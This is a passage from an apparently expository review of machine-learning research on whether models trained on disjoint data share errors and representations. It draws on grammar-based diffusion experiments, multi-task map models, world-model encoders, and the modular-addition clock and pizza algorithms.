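The grammar is an example of the Random Hierarchy Model, introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Each string starts as one symbol at the top of a tree. That symbol expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and after L rounds the string has s^L visible symbols. Every level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each symbol can expand in m equally likely ways. No two symbols share an expansion. The experimenter draws the rules at random once, then keeps them fixed.

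Here is a small example with v = 3, m = 2, L = 2 and s = 2:

- A → P Q or R P
- B → Q Q or P R
- C → Q P or R R
- P → ab or ca
- Q → bb or ac
- R → bc or cc

The top symbol is A, B or C with equal probability. If A expands into P Q, P into "ab" and Q into "ac", the result is "abac". The string "abab" is invalid even though "ab" is a valid pair, because no symbol expands into P P. The string follows the level-1 rules, which govern pairs of letters, but breaks the level-2 rules, which govern pairs of hidden symbols.

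The number of valid strings is v × m^((s^L − 1)/(s − 1)), since there are v possible top symbols and m choices at each expansion. The small grammar has three expansions per string and therefore 3 × 2³ = 24 valid strings. With v = 16, m = 4, L = 3 and s = 2, a string has eight symbols and the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expansions. That gives 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 valid strings, or one in 16,384 of the possible strings of that length.

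All valid strings are equally likely, so, as with uniform play in Othello, the generator adds no biases of its own to complicate the comparison. The belief propagation algorithm computes the exact probability of any missing symbol by passing probabilities up and down the tree.

### What a diffusion model learns

Favero and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to repair damaged data. During training, a program replaces some of the symbols in a string with random ones. The network learns a function, called the score, that estimates how likely each symbol is to be the original at each position. To generate a new string, the model starts with random symbols and repairs them in many small steps.

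Suppose the first letter of a string from the small grammar is missing and the rest is "bac". The grammar allows "abac" and "bbac" with equal probability, so the right answer is 50% for each letter. But if the training sample contains "abac" and not "bbac", predicting "a" with certainty minimises the training loss. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would generate only copies of its training strings. Another such model, trained on a sample containing "bbac" and not "abac", would answer "b".

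Favero and colleagues split the function that minimises the training loss into two parts:

g = ḡ + ξ

The population part, ḡ, is the best function for the whole distribution, so it is the same for every sample. The residual, ξ, depends on which examples the sample contains. In the small grammar, the population part gives "a" a probability of 0.5. The residual is +0.5 for the first model and −0.5 for the second.

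They argue that networks learn the residual later and support this with a calculation for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates the training of very wide networks. Kernel regression learns a function as a sum of patterns, each at its own speed. The patterns in the population part draw on the whole sample, so the method learns them at a speed that hardly depends on P, the number of training examples. The residual consists mostly of sharp features around individual examples. Each example supplies only 1/P of the training signal, so these features take longer to learn in a larger sample. At noise level σ, learning them takes time at least proportional to P/σ^ν, where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is.

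The calculation assumes continuous data, little noise and training points that are far apart, so it doesn't strictly cover a grammar. But in the researchers' experiments with grammars, text and images, memorisation also began at a time roughly proportional to P. That time depended more on the number of training steps than on how often the model saw each example. In small networks, using the whole dataset at every step instead of a small batch hardly changed when memorisation began.

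Limited network size can't explain why memorisation was delayed in the grammar experiments, because those networks had 400 to 700 million parameters and eventually memorised their samples. It might keep a smaller network from ever memorising. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a compact network can represent the true score, while the network size needed to represent the training set's score grows with the sample size.

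### How much data the rules require

The first grammar experiment used a grammar with 262,144 valid strings. Favero and colleagues trained models on 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 strings. At regular intervals, they had each model generate 1,024 strings and counted how many broke the rules and how many were copies of training strings.

The sample complexity, or number of strings needed to learn all the rules, is about v × m^(L+1) = 4,096. Models trained on 256 or 1,024 strings produced valid strings only once they started copying training strings. With 4,096 or 16,384 strings, the proportion of invalid strings fell below 15% before copying began. One model, trained on 16,384 strings and stopped early, used all the rules about equally often, as the generator does.

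Even a perfect model that had memorised nothing would reproduce a training string about 6% of the time, because a sample of 16,384 strings contains a sixteenth of all valid strings.

The formula for sample complexity comes from an earlier study by Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. A network can discover that "ab" and "ca" are expansions of the same symbol by noticing that they appear in similar contexts. To do so, it has to detect correlations between symbols in different parts of the string. For rules at level ℓ, these correlations have a typical size of 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)), while the sampling noise in P strings is about 1/√(v²mP). The two are equal when

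P = v × m^(ℓ+1)

Each higher level therefore needs m times as much data. The data needed by a simple clustering algorithm based on these correlations grew by the same factor, so the difficulty isn't specific to one neural network. The correlations come from the random choice of rules, so they recur in every sample from the same grammar but would be different under a new set of rules.

### Two models with no training strings in common

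For the disjoint-sample experiment, Favero and colleagues used a deeper grammar with v = 16, m = 3, L = 5 and s = 2. Its strings have 32 symbols, and about 10¹⁶ of them are valid. Each of the two models trained on 1,024 strings, with none in common. The table compares this sample size with the formula:

| Level | Visible symbols under one rule | Strings needed | 1,024 divided by strings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
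| 1 | 2 | 144 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 432 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,296 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 16 | 3,888 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 32 | 11,664 | 0.09 |

By this estimate, the models could learn only the two lowest levels. Level 3 is borderline because the formula omits constant factors, but levels 4 and 5 are clearly too hard to learn. The measured errors fit the estimate. Errors at levels 1 and 2 fell during ordinary training, while errors at levels 4 and 5 became small only when the model began to copy its training strings.

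The researchers compared the two models by giving them damaged versions of 1,024 test strings and computing the average Hellinger distance between their predictions. The distance stayed stable until memorisation began and then jumped.

The models were trained on separate samples, so a quirk of one sample can't explain the earlier agreement. The agreement also doesn't show that they had learned the whole grammar, since both were still breaking its deeper rules. Suppose a model follows levels 1 and 2 perfectly and chooses everything above them at random. At each of the seven higher expansions, 48 of the 256 possible pairs are valid, so only about one in 120,000 of its strings would be valid. Two such models could agree perfectly on how to repair any damaged string and still generate almost no valid strings.

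In the small grammar, for example, if a string starts with "aba" and its last letter is missing, that letter must be "c", because "abab" breaks a level-2 rule. A model that has learned only the level-1 rules assigns "b" and "c" equal probability. The predictions of two such models have a Hellinger distance of 0 from each other and 0.54 from the true distribution.

Of the five causes, learning bias best describes the models' shared failure on the deeper rules. With too little data, the models rely on local rules, regardless of which strings they receive. This bias is unusual because it leads them towards part of the true grammar and fades as the sample grows. Training on samples of several sizes is a better test for it than changing the architecture. A new architecture may not reveal the bias, since other methods that rely on the same correlations would also miss the deeper rules.

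Two models could also agree on the same incomplete rules if their training stops too soon, even with unlimited data. In the earlier study, models that received fresh strings at every step still learned the lower levels first.

Before memorisation begins, the two models' predictions agree, although the strings they generate break the grammar's deeper rules. Once it begins, the strings become valid because they are copies of training strings, while the models' predictions move apart. Their predictions for new strings also get worse, so the valid strings don't show that the models have learned the grammar better.

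### How strong the evidence is

A stable distance between two models is weak evidence unless the models are also learning something. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) describes generalisation as the trained model depending extremely weakly on its particular dataset. A model that always gave every symbol the same probability would fit that description perfectly, despite having learned nothing. The errors at levels 1 and 2 are essential because they show that the models in the grammar experiment had learned some real structure.

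The average distance could also hide differences at low noise. Two reasonable models should give similar answers when almost every symbol in a string is random, because the string then contains little information about the original. Small differences in what they learned matter more when only one symbol is wrong. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that image models trained on disjoint sets still diverged at low noise, even though their outputs at high noise had converged. Reporting the distance for each noise level would show whether this also happens with grammars.

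Favero and colleagues measured how far one pair of models were from each other, but not how far each was from the exact answer. Belief propagation would make that measurement possible. For now, we know that both models broke the deeper rules, but not how much of their error they shared.

Related evidence from images suggests that agreement can come from quite coarse information. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained diffusion models on two non-overlapping sets of photographs. A simple linear formula that uses only the average image and the covariances between pixels predicted much of what the models generated. These statistics were nearly identical in the two sets. When the researchers divided the photographs so that the statistics differed, the models agreed much less.

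### Which strings a model memorises first

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that models memorise strings made of common parts first. The jump in distance therefore need not mean that models memorise all training strings at once.

The grammar had v = 6, m = 4, L = 4 and s = 2, and the models were trained on 20,000 different strings out of about 6.4 billion valid ones. The standard grammar makes all valid strings equally likely, so the experiment changed the rule probabilities at one level. At that level, the kth expansion of a symbol had probability proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 1, the four expansions have probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

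For each training string, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which it appeared among 100,000 generated strings. More probable strings tended to appear earlier. Repetition can't explain this, because every string occurred only once in the training set. The trend was unclear only for one grammar, which had uneven probabilities at the top of the tree.

Models also memorised parts of strings before they produced noticeable numbers of complete copies. To measure this, the researchers had to allow for valid parts that match the training data by chance. If a fraction f of all valid parts appears in the training set, and a fraction c of the generated parts does, their measure is

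λ = (c − f) / (1 − f)

For example, if 30% of valid parts are in the training set and 44% of generated parts are, λ is 0.2. A model would produce this result if it copied 20% of its output from the training set and generated the rest fairly. A positive λ can also come from other distortions, such as producing common parts too often.

As memorisation began, the models used the most frequent rules more often than the generator does and rare rules less often. This phase lasted longer in smaller models. Stopping training when the test loss started to rise usually avoided it, but the rise in loss and the shift in rule use could occur so close together that a checkpoint saved late would come after the right stopping point.

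This matters for disjoint samples because two models could overuse the same common rules even though they share no training strings. Early memorisation might therefore add a shared error while making other predictions diverge. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues didn't pair models to test this. Two models trained on the same sample would probably also memorise many of the same strings first.

### Next-word models

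Language models that predict the next word might behave differently from diffusion models, which see damaged text on both sides of a gap. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), transformers and convolutional networks learned to predict the last symbol of strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. As the training set grew, they learned progressively deeper hidden symbols at predictable sample sizes, and their test loss fell in steps.

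According to *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), a model with enough data for level ℓ but not for the next level predicts the last symbol approximately as if its context were only the s^ℓ − 1 symbols before it. With s = 2 and ℓ = 2, that is three symbols. Two next-word models trained on disjoint samples of this size should therefore agree on a short-context prediction, even where earlier symbols rule that prediction out.

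The pattern may depend on the grammar. In a dense grammar, the number of rules per symbol grows with the vocabulary size, while in a sparse one it stays roughly constant. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that transformers learned dense grammars one level at a time. Even with one-level grammars, training time was proportional to the vocabulary size for dense grammars but only to its square root for sparse ones. An experimenter who trains one pair of models on a dense grammar and another pair on a sparse one, for the same number of steps, could therefore find that only the second pair has learned the rules.

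The Random Hierarchy Model also has an unrealistically regular tree. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) allows expansions of different lengths, so the tree varies from string to string. The amount of data needed to learn to identify the top symbol still followed a power law in the number of rules and the vocabulary size, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

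Next-word models can also generalise before they memorise. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the previous one. A model can predict such a sequence by estimating the probabilities from the symbols it has seen so far, or by recognising one of the chains from its training set. With some numbers of training chains, the model used the first method only briefly before shifting towards the second. Training two models on disjoint sets of chains would show whether they agree while they estimate probabilities and diverge as they memorise.

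Wang and colleagues give one reason to expect less agreement between next-word models than between diffusion models. A diffusion model can turn the same initial noise into an image through a fixed sequence of steps, whereas a language model usually makes a new random choice for each word. This randomness affects the generated texts, but researchers can avoid it by giving both models the same context and comparing their next-word probabilities.

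*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) trained a GPT-2-style transformer on 268 million strings from the Random Hierarchy Model and used belief propagation to compute the exact probability of each next symbol. It used one grammar and one training run, so there was no second model to compare. Training a few more models with the same setup, each on a smaller, disjoint sample, would directly test whether they share errors.

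### Hidden Markov processes

A hidden Markov process is another generator for which the correct predictions can be computed exactly. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. A common example, mess3, has three hidden states. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) used it to generate sequences of ten symbols, short enough to study every prediction in detail.

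*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that a linear map can recover these belief states from a transformer's activations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same for recurrent networks. The belief states are true structure because they determine the best predictions. But a transformer with hand-chosen weights can solve one of the tasks perfectly without the linear arrangement, so trained networks may share it partly because of a learning bias.

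*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared models across seeds and architectures. Five transformers with different seeds had almost the same error at each position in a sequence. The average error was 0.411 bits for LSTMs and 0.024 bits for Mamba models, and the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.01 bits for both. The size of the error depended much more on the architecture than on the seed. As with perplexity in the earlier grammar study, two models with errors of the same size can make different mistakes.

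### What a same-sample pair would add

In the experiment with disjoint samples, the jump in distance coincides with memorisation, which suggests that the models separate because they fit different strings. But networks with different seeds might drift apart late in training whatever their data. If a control pair trained on the same sample with different seeds stays close, the different samples explain the separation, whereas if it separates as much as the disjoint pair, the seeds do.

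*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that diffusion models trained independently on one image dataset produced nearly indistinguishable pictures from the same initial noise. Without a matching pair trained on disjoint samples, this result can't show how much the common dataset contributed. Fehlauer and colleagues also compared models trained on the same sample, measuring the KL divergence between language models with different seeds.

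The variances from the section on experimental design give a way to calculate the sample's contribution. For two models with different seeds, the expected squared difference between their outputs is:

- 2(V_D + V_P + V_PD) with separate samples
- 2(V_P + V_PD) with the same sample

The difference is 2V_D, twice the variance due to the sample. The same subtraction works for the squared Hellinger distance, H² = ½ Σ(√p − √q)², if the variances are those of the square roots of the probabilities. The ½ cancels the factor of 2, so the difference is the variance due to the sample, summed over all possible symbols. For the subtraction to work, the experimenter has to average H² instead of H.

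Suppose that before memorisation the average H² is 0.010 for disjoint pairs and 0.008 for same-sample pairs. The sample then accounts for 0.002, or a fifth of the disagreement between disjoint pairs. Sampling quirks would therefore be affecting predictions before the models produce any obvious copies of their training data. If the averages after memorisation are 0.20 and 0.03, the sample accounts for 0.17, or 85%.

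Neither distance measures the average error b, because an error that both models make cancels when we subtract one model's output from the other's. To measure b, the experimenter would compare the models with the exact answers from belief propagation. The experimenter could also compute the best answers for someone who knows only levels 1 and 2, by treating each group of four symbols as independent of the rest. If both models match these answers, their shared error comes from missing the deeper rules, while any further deviations they share mean they have another learning bias in common.

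The design proposed for Othello would also work here, with samples of two sizes. In the five-level grammar, samples of 1,024 strings would reproduce the existing result, while samples of 50,000 would be well above the 11,664 needed for the deepest rules. Models trained on the larger samples should still agree before they memorise, but the strings they agree on should now follow the whole grammar.

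## Different tasks over one world: when internal representations converge

The two grammar models shared no training strings, but both learned to repair damaged strings. An experimenter can also give two models different tasks in the same world and compare their internal representations, though not their answers. If the representations are similar, the models have probably either learned the same facts about the world or arranged their inputs alike because of a common learning bias.

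### Seven kinds of question about one map

Park ran this test in the map world, where models see only a random four-digit number for each of the 5,075 cities. The seven tasks ask for:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of a triangle
- the perimeter of a polygon
- whether a city lies inside the shape formed by several others
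- whether two line segments cross

Park trained small transformers from random starting weights on one, two or three of these tasks, with three seeds. The single-task models learned every task well except the crossing task. Models did learn the crossing task when it was paired with any other task.

The single-task models arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced thin threads of cities, angles produced a sheet, and compass directions produced separate clusters. CKA, the similarity score from 0 to 1, was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different tasks. Even models trained on the same task could differ considerably between seeds.

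For models trained on two tasks, CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations that Park compared across seeds. Pairs of models with no task in common averaged about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, and adding a third task made little difference there. Two-task models trained on the same tasks with different seeds scored at least 0.89.

These scores are far above chance. Each representation has 256 numbers per city, and the comparison covers about 4,500 cities, so by the shuffling formula given earlier, unrelated representations would average at most about 0.06. The failed crossing model is another rough baseline, since it received the same city numbers as the other models but its CKA with them was close to zero.

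### Why more tasks might make models agree

Park's result supports one of the mechanisms behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that each additional task narrows the range of representations a model can use. Models with disjoint tasks share no training questions, so they can't have become similar by memorising the same ones.

The extra tasks seem to change how a network arranges information that a single task can already provide. A complete table of distances determines the whole map, apart from shifting, rotating or reflecting it, so the distance task should leave little choice. Yet the distance models had the least typical representations. The extra tasks therefore can't be helping simply by ruling out wrong maps.

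A related short paper, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, suggests how training on several tasks makes representations converge. It reports that all the models contain a linear map of the world, but that multi-task training amplifies this map until it dominates the representation. This can raise CKA, a measure of representational similarity, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most.

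For example, suppose two models each represent the same map in two dimensions and something unrelated in two others. If the map dimensions each have variance s and the others each have variance u, the models' CKA is s² / (s² + u²). It is 0.5 when the variances are equal and 0.85 when the map's variance is 2.4 times as large. Both models contain the full map in both cases, so CKA can rise from 0.5 to 0.85 without either model containing more geographic information.

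There is also a theoretical reason to expect the map. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) considered a system that receives noisy observations of a hidden point and estimates which side of each of several lines the point is on. They proved that if the system gives the correct probability for every answer, its internal state must contain the best estimate of the point's position. For a point on a plane, two non-parallel lines are enough.

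The proof works because each probability determines how far the system's best estimate is from a dividing line. Suppose the observations leave the point's position uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. If the system gives an 84% probability that the point is to the right of the vertical line at 0.3, its best estimate must be one standard deviation to the right, at 0.4. If it gives a 98% probability that the point is above the horizontal line at 0.2, its best estimate is about two standard deviations above, also at 0.4. The system's best estimate of the position is therefore (0.4, 0.4).

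Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the boundary the position is on. Park's questions have exact answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It also doesn't establish whether the position will dominate the representation.

### What the map experiment leaves open

All of Park's models have the same architecture, so a learning bias could account for part of the similarity. They also all learn geometric tasks about a single world. It's less clear that tasks as different as translation and arithmetic would push models towards one representation.

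Models trained on more tasks also see more questions. Each task supplies a million, so a two-task model trains on two million different questions and a single-task model on one million. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks. An experimenter could check whether the number of questions explains it instead by training single-task models on two or three million.

The models also share the same city numbers. They placed cities whose numbers begin with 0 in separate clusters, probably because numerical answers never begin with 0. These clusters are unrelated to geography, and Park left those cities out of the comparison. Giving the cities different numbers in each training set would remove any other similarity caused by the numbering.

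Similar representations may also diverge when models learn something new. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and taught it about the 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using 100,000 new questions from a single task. When that task was angles, the model could also use the new cities in other tasks, but when it was distances, the model could use them only for distances.

When Park introduced the new cities through two tasks, the combinations that included distance did worse than the better of their two tasks alone. Probes trained on the old cities also had errors nearly ten times as large on the new ones. In a summary for the ICML conference, Park writes that the model puts the new cities in a "disconnected corner" of its map.

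A model trained with these cities from the start located them as well as any others, so their location isn't the problem. Two models with nearly the same map could therefore disagree about a new city if one learned about it from distances and the other from angles.

### Simulators that see through different encoders

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied what models see instead of what they have to answer. They studied learned simulators, which predict what happens next in an environment. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses these numbers and an action, such as a push, to predict the numbers for the next picture.

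Li and colleagues kept the encoders fixed and trained predictors in five simulated environments, including two navigation tasks and one with a rope. The predictors were all six-layer transformers, but the encoders came from different image models: DINOv2 in four sizes, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers, while ResNet is an older convolutional network.

Each predictor's score measures how many nearest neighbours it shared with a reference predictor, which used the smallest DINOv2 encoder. Over ten passes through the data, the scores for SigLIP and MAE rose in most environments, while ResNet's stayed lowest. The rise didn't continue steadily in longer runs of up to about 50 passes.

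Learning to predict the environment seems to have created some similarity among the predictors that didn't come from their encoders, which already had something in common. After one pass, the predictors were usually less similar to each other than the encoders were, but their similarity had often risen again by the tenth. The predictors also didn't generally become more like their own encoders.

Poor performance alone doesn't explain ResNet's low score. In the navigation task PointMaze, the simulator with the ResNet encoder succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the simulators with the three larger DINOv2 encoders (72 to 74%). Models can therefore perform about equally well with quite different representations.

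Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together, using small trained networks to connect the first three layers of one to the last three of another. The table shows how often the combined simulators succeeded at planning:

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
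| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The reference DINOv2 simulator succeeded 100% of the time in PointMaze and 90% in Wall without stitching. The rates were 100% and 86% for SigLIP, and 88% and 56% for MAE. Stitching therefore preserved most of the performance in PointMaze but much less of it in Wall.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures in Wall to MAE lacking information needed for planning, but that explanation seems incomplete. The whole MAE simulator succeeded 56% of the time, and everything it used had to pass through its first three layers, so the information was present in those layers. The connecting network failed to convert it into a form the other model's layers could use.

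The successes also need controls. Smith and colleagues showed that stitching can succeed even with a sender made of random noise, but all the senders in this comparison were trained models. The study also varied only the encoder, so a common sample or the predictors' shared architecture could explain some of the similarity.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the best-known case in which networks that gave the same answers seemed to work differently inside. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers usually train networks with a larger wraparound number, often 59, which gives only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add.

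Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two methods that networks use. The clock method, which earlier work led by Neel Nanda had discovered, solves 10 + 3 as follows:

1. Place the numbers on a circle, 30° apart, so that 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
3. Choose the number at that angle, which is 1.

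The pizza method starts from the same circle:

1. Find the midpoint between the points for 10 and 3. It lies inside the circle, in the direction 15°.
2. Draw a line through the midpoint and the centre. This line points to 15° one way and 195° the other.
3. Double either angle to get 30° (or 390°, which is the same direction), and choose 1.

The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this line, and other sums have their own lines, which divide the disc like a pizza. The method can't distinguish the sums of opposite numbers, because their midpoints are all at the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks solve this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

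The methods also give different scores to a possible answer c, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score is lower when a and b are far apart on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza score is 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Attention lets a transformer adjust how strongly each input affects the result, and it can perform the multiplication that the clock method needs. The constant-attention network behaved as the pizza method predicts. When the researchers isolated one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Increasing the role of attention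 moved networks from the pizza method towards the clock method, though all the networks compared had perfect validation accuracy.

Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones met the researchers' strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles as a robust finding across studies of modular addition.

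### The case for a single method

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, you can find 10 + 3 on a clock from remainders:

1. Divided by 3, the numbers 10 and 3 leave remainders of 1 and 0. The answer must leave 1, so it is 1, 4, 7 or 10.
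2. Divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5. The answer must leave 1, so it is 1, 5 or 9.
3. Only 1 is on both lists.

This doesn't work exactly for 59, which is prime. But each circle in a network can narrow the answer to numbers that lie close together on that circle. Several circles together single out one number. McCracken and colleagues found that, in many networks, they could replace neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicted.

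Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock method doesn't arise naturally at all. They model each first-layer neuron as the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. If the waves are aligned, the neurons for one circle together form the pizza's disc. If the waves are independent, the neurons keep the positions of a and b separate, forming a torus, or doughnut shape.

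Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks and found almost the same distribution of wave alignments with constant attention as with ordinary attention. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock contained the disc associated with the pizza. A simpler network that receives the two inputs side by side learned a torus. They place the torus in the same family as the disc because a linear map can turn a torus into a disc.

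This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer start the calculation in much the same way. It doesn't fully explain why Zhong and colleagues found such different patterns in the final scores. The argument also depends on neurons following simple waves, which may not hold for the networks without clear circles. The linear map works in only one direction, because a disc no longer distinguishes the pair 1 and 7 from the pair 2 and 8.

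Whether two networks count as similar also depends on the measure. The table gives CKA for idealised representations, calculated over all possible sums for an odd modulus such as 59. The calculation assumes that if a network has several circles, they are equally strong.

| Representations compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Pizza disc and torus, same circle | 0.71 |
| Pizza disc and the clock's summed angle, same circle | 0 |
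| Two pizza networks with three circles each, one in common | 0.33 |
| Two pizza networks with no circle in common | 0 |

With a modulus of 59, a network can use any of 29 different circles. If two pizza networks each used three at random, their CKA would average only about 0.10, even though both would use the same method and give the same answers. A low CKA score is therefore weak evidence that networks work differently.

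A lookup table would also give the correct answers, without any circles. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) attributes such features to a learning bias towards a large margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of how training produces similar features for a wider class of operations.

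### Combining shuffles

The same dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, or shuffles. If three cups are in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. A network receives two such shuffles and must output the single shuffle with the same effect.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them. To score a possible answer, the network in effect undoes it and measures how close the result is to no shuffle. In the example, undoing the right answer returns all three cups to their places, while undoing a wrong answer returns at most one cup.

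A later study led by Dashiell Stander proposed that neurons instead work with sets of shuffles, such as all those that move cup A to third place. Each neuron provides evidence against one set, and together the neurons rule out all but one answer.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains both observations. The matrices move the points in a small set to one another's positions, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. The shuffles that send a given point to the same place form one of the sets that Stander's group noticed.

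To test this account, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five items and wrote a program that used the account to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100. A similar program based only on the sets guaranteed nothing for any network.

The networks had the same architecture and were perfectly accurate, yet 45% departed from the proposed structure in identifiable ways. Some had less evenly organised neurons, and others lacked some of the expected neurons. All 100 had the basic properties that both earlier studies described, so these departures don't prove that some networks used a different method. They do show that networks described as using one method can vary a lot.

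### What similar representations add to matching answers

Knowing how networks work inside can help researchers predict which mistakes they will share. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It got every sum wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart, while a clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. Two pizza networks reduced to the same circle should therefore fail on many of the same sums, even though their answers before the reduction were no more alike than those of a pizza network and a clock network.

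In the map world, similar representations are evidence that models trained on different tasks have learned the same map, which their answers can't show directly. To test whether models can share a wrong map, an experimenter could move 100 cities to false positions before generating the questions, then train two models on disjoint tasks. If probes trained on the other cities put the moved cities at the same false positions in both models, the models would share an error without ever having answered the same question.

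CKA would probably not reveal the error, because the two models would represent the false positions as similarly as the true ones. Even if one of them were compared with a model trained on the correct map, the score might barely fall, because only about 2% of the cities would be in different positions. The experimenter should therefore also compare each city's decoded position with its true position.

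## Whether the results carry over to natural data

An experiment in a synthetic world can prove that a given cause can make models agree. Krestnikov's models, for example, showed no preference for the truth when a consistent false rule was equally common, so training alone doesn't guarantee such a preference. These experiments also measure the size of the effect, but it depends on numbers the experimenter picked, such as how often each context appears in the sample. A synthetic result is therefore mostly a prediction about the direction of the effect in natural data, and that prediction still needs to be tested.

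### What changes in natural text

Natural text comes from a mix of many sources, usually unlabelled. Mixing sources weakens artefacts peculiar to one source, because independent mistakes by different writers tend to cancel, as they did for Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts. It does not weaken a misconception that most writers share. It also gives models a new way to disagree, since two models may both have learned the right answer while one imitates a textbook and the other a forum.

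People also copy text, including its errors. Suppose someone invents a false date and 50 web pages repeat it. If a researcher splits the pages at random into two halves and trains a model on each, the chance that all 50 land in the same half is about one in 560 trillion. Each model's training data will contain the false date around 25 times. Although the error began as an accident, it behaves like a generator artefact because using separate samples doesn't remove it.

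Word and fact frequencies are very uneven, which makes sampling quirks larger among rare items. The text Jumelet and Zuidema generated from their large grammar follows Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls roughly in proportion to its rank, with almost the same parameters as the original books. But the frequencies of rare words were more erratic in the books, probably because words cluster. A character's name, for example, may appear 300 times in one novel and nowhere else. If so, a natural corpus would contain larger quirks than a generated one with the same number of words.

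Developers train language models further after pretraining, for example on answers that people have rated or that another model wrote. If several companies use the same public datasets or train on each other's outputs, their models can share errors even if their pretraining corpora didn't overlap. Private data could instead make a company's errors more distinctive. The closest synthetic evidence is Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which a preference for an animal passed from one model to another through number sequences, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models.

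### Two sets of faces

Favero and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment with photographs. They trained two diffusion models on disjoint sets of 2,048 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and had both models generate pictures from the same random noise at intervals during training. The two models' pictures were nearly identical until the models began to memorise. After that, the pictures grew steadily less alike, and each model's came to resemble its own training set.

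This agreement depends on the noise. Many diffusion models start from noise and then add fresh noise after every step. Favero and colleagues gave both models the same starting noise and the same added noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested how much each matters, mainly using published face models trained on 100,000 images. They measured the similarity of the final pictures on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarity averaged 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it was different, while the starting noise hardly mattered.

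The two models produce the same face only when they start from the same noise. Sharing the noise may also make weak models look more alike than they are. Emmerling and colleagues got similar pictures from two models trained on only 500 butterfly images each, although these models could barely remove noise in the early steps.

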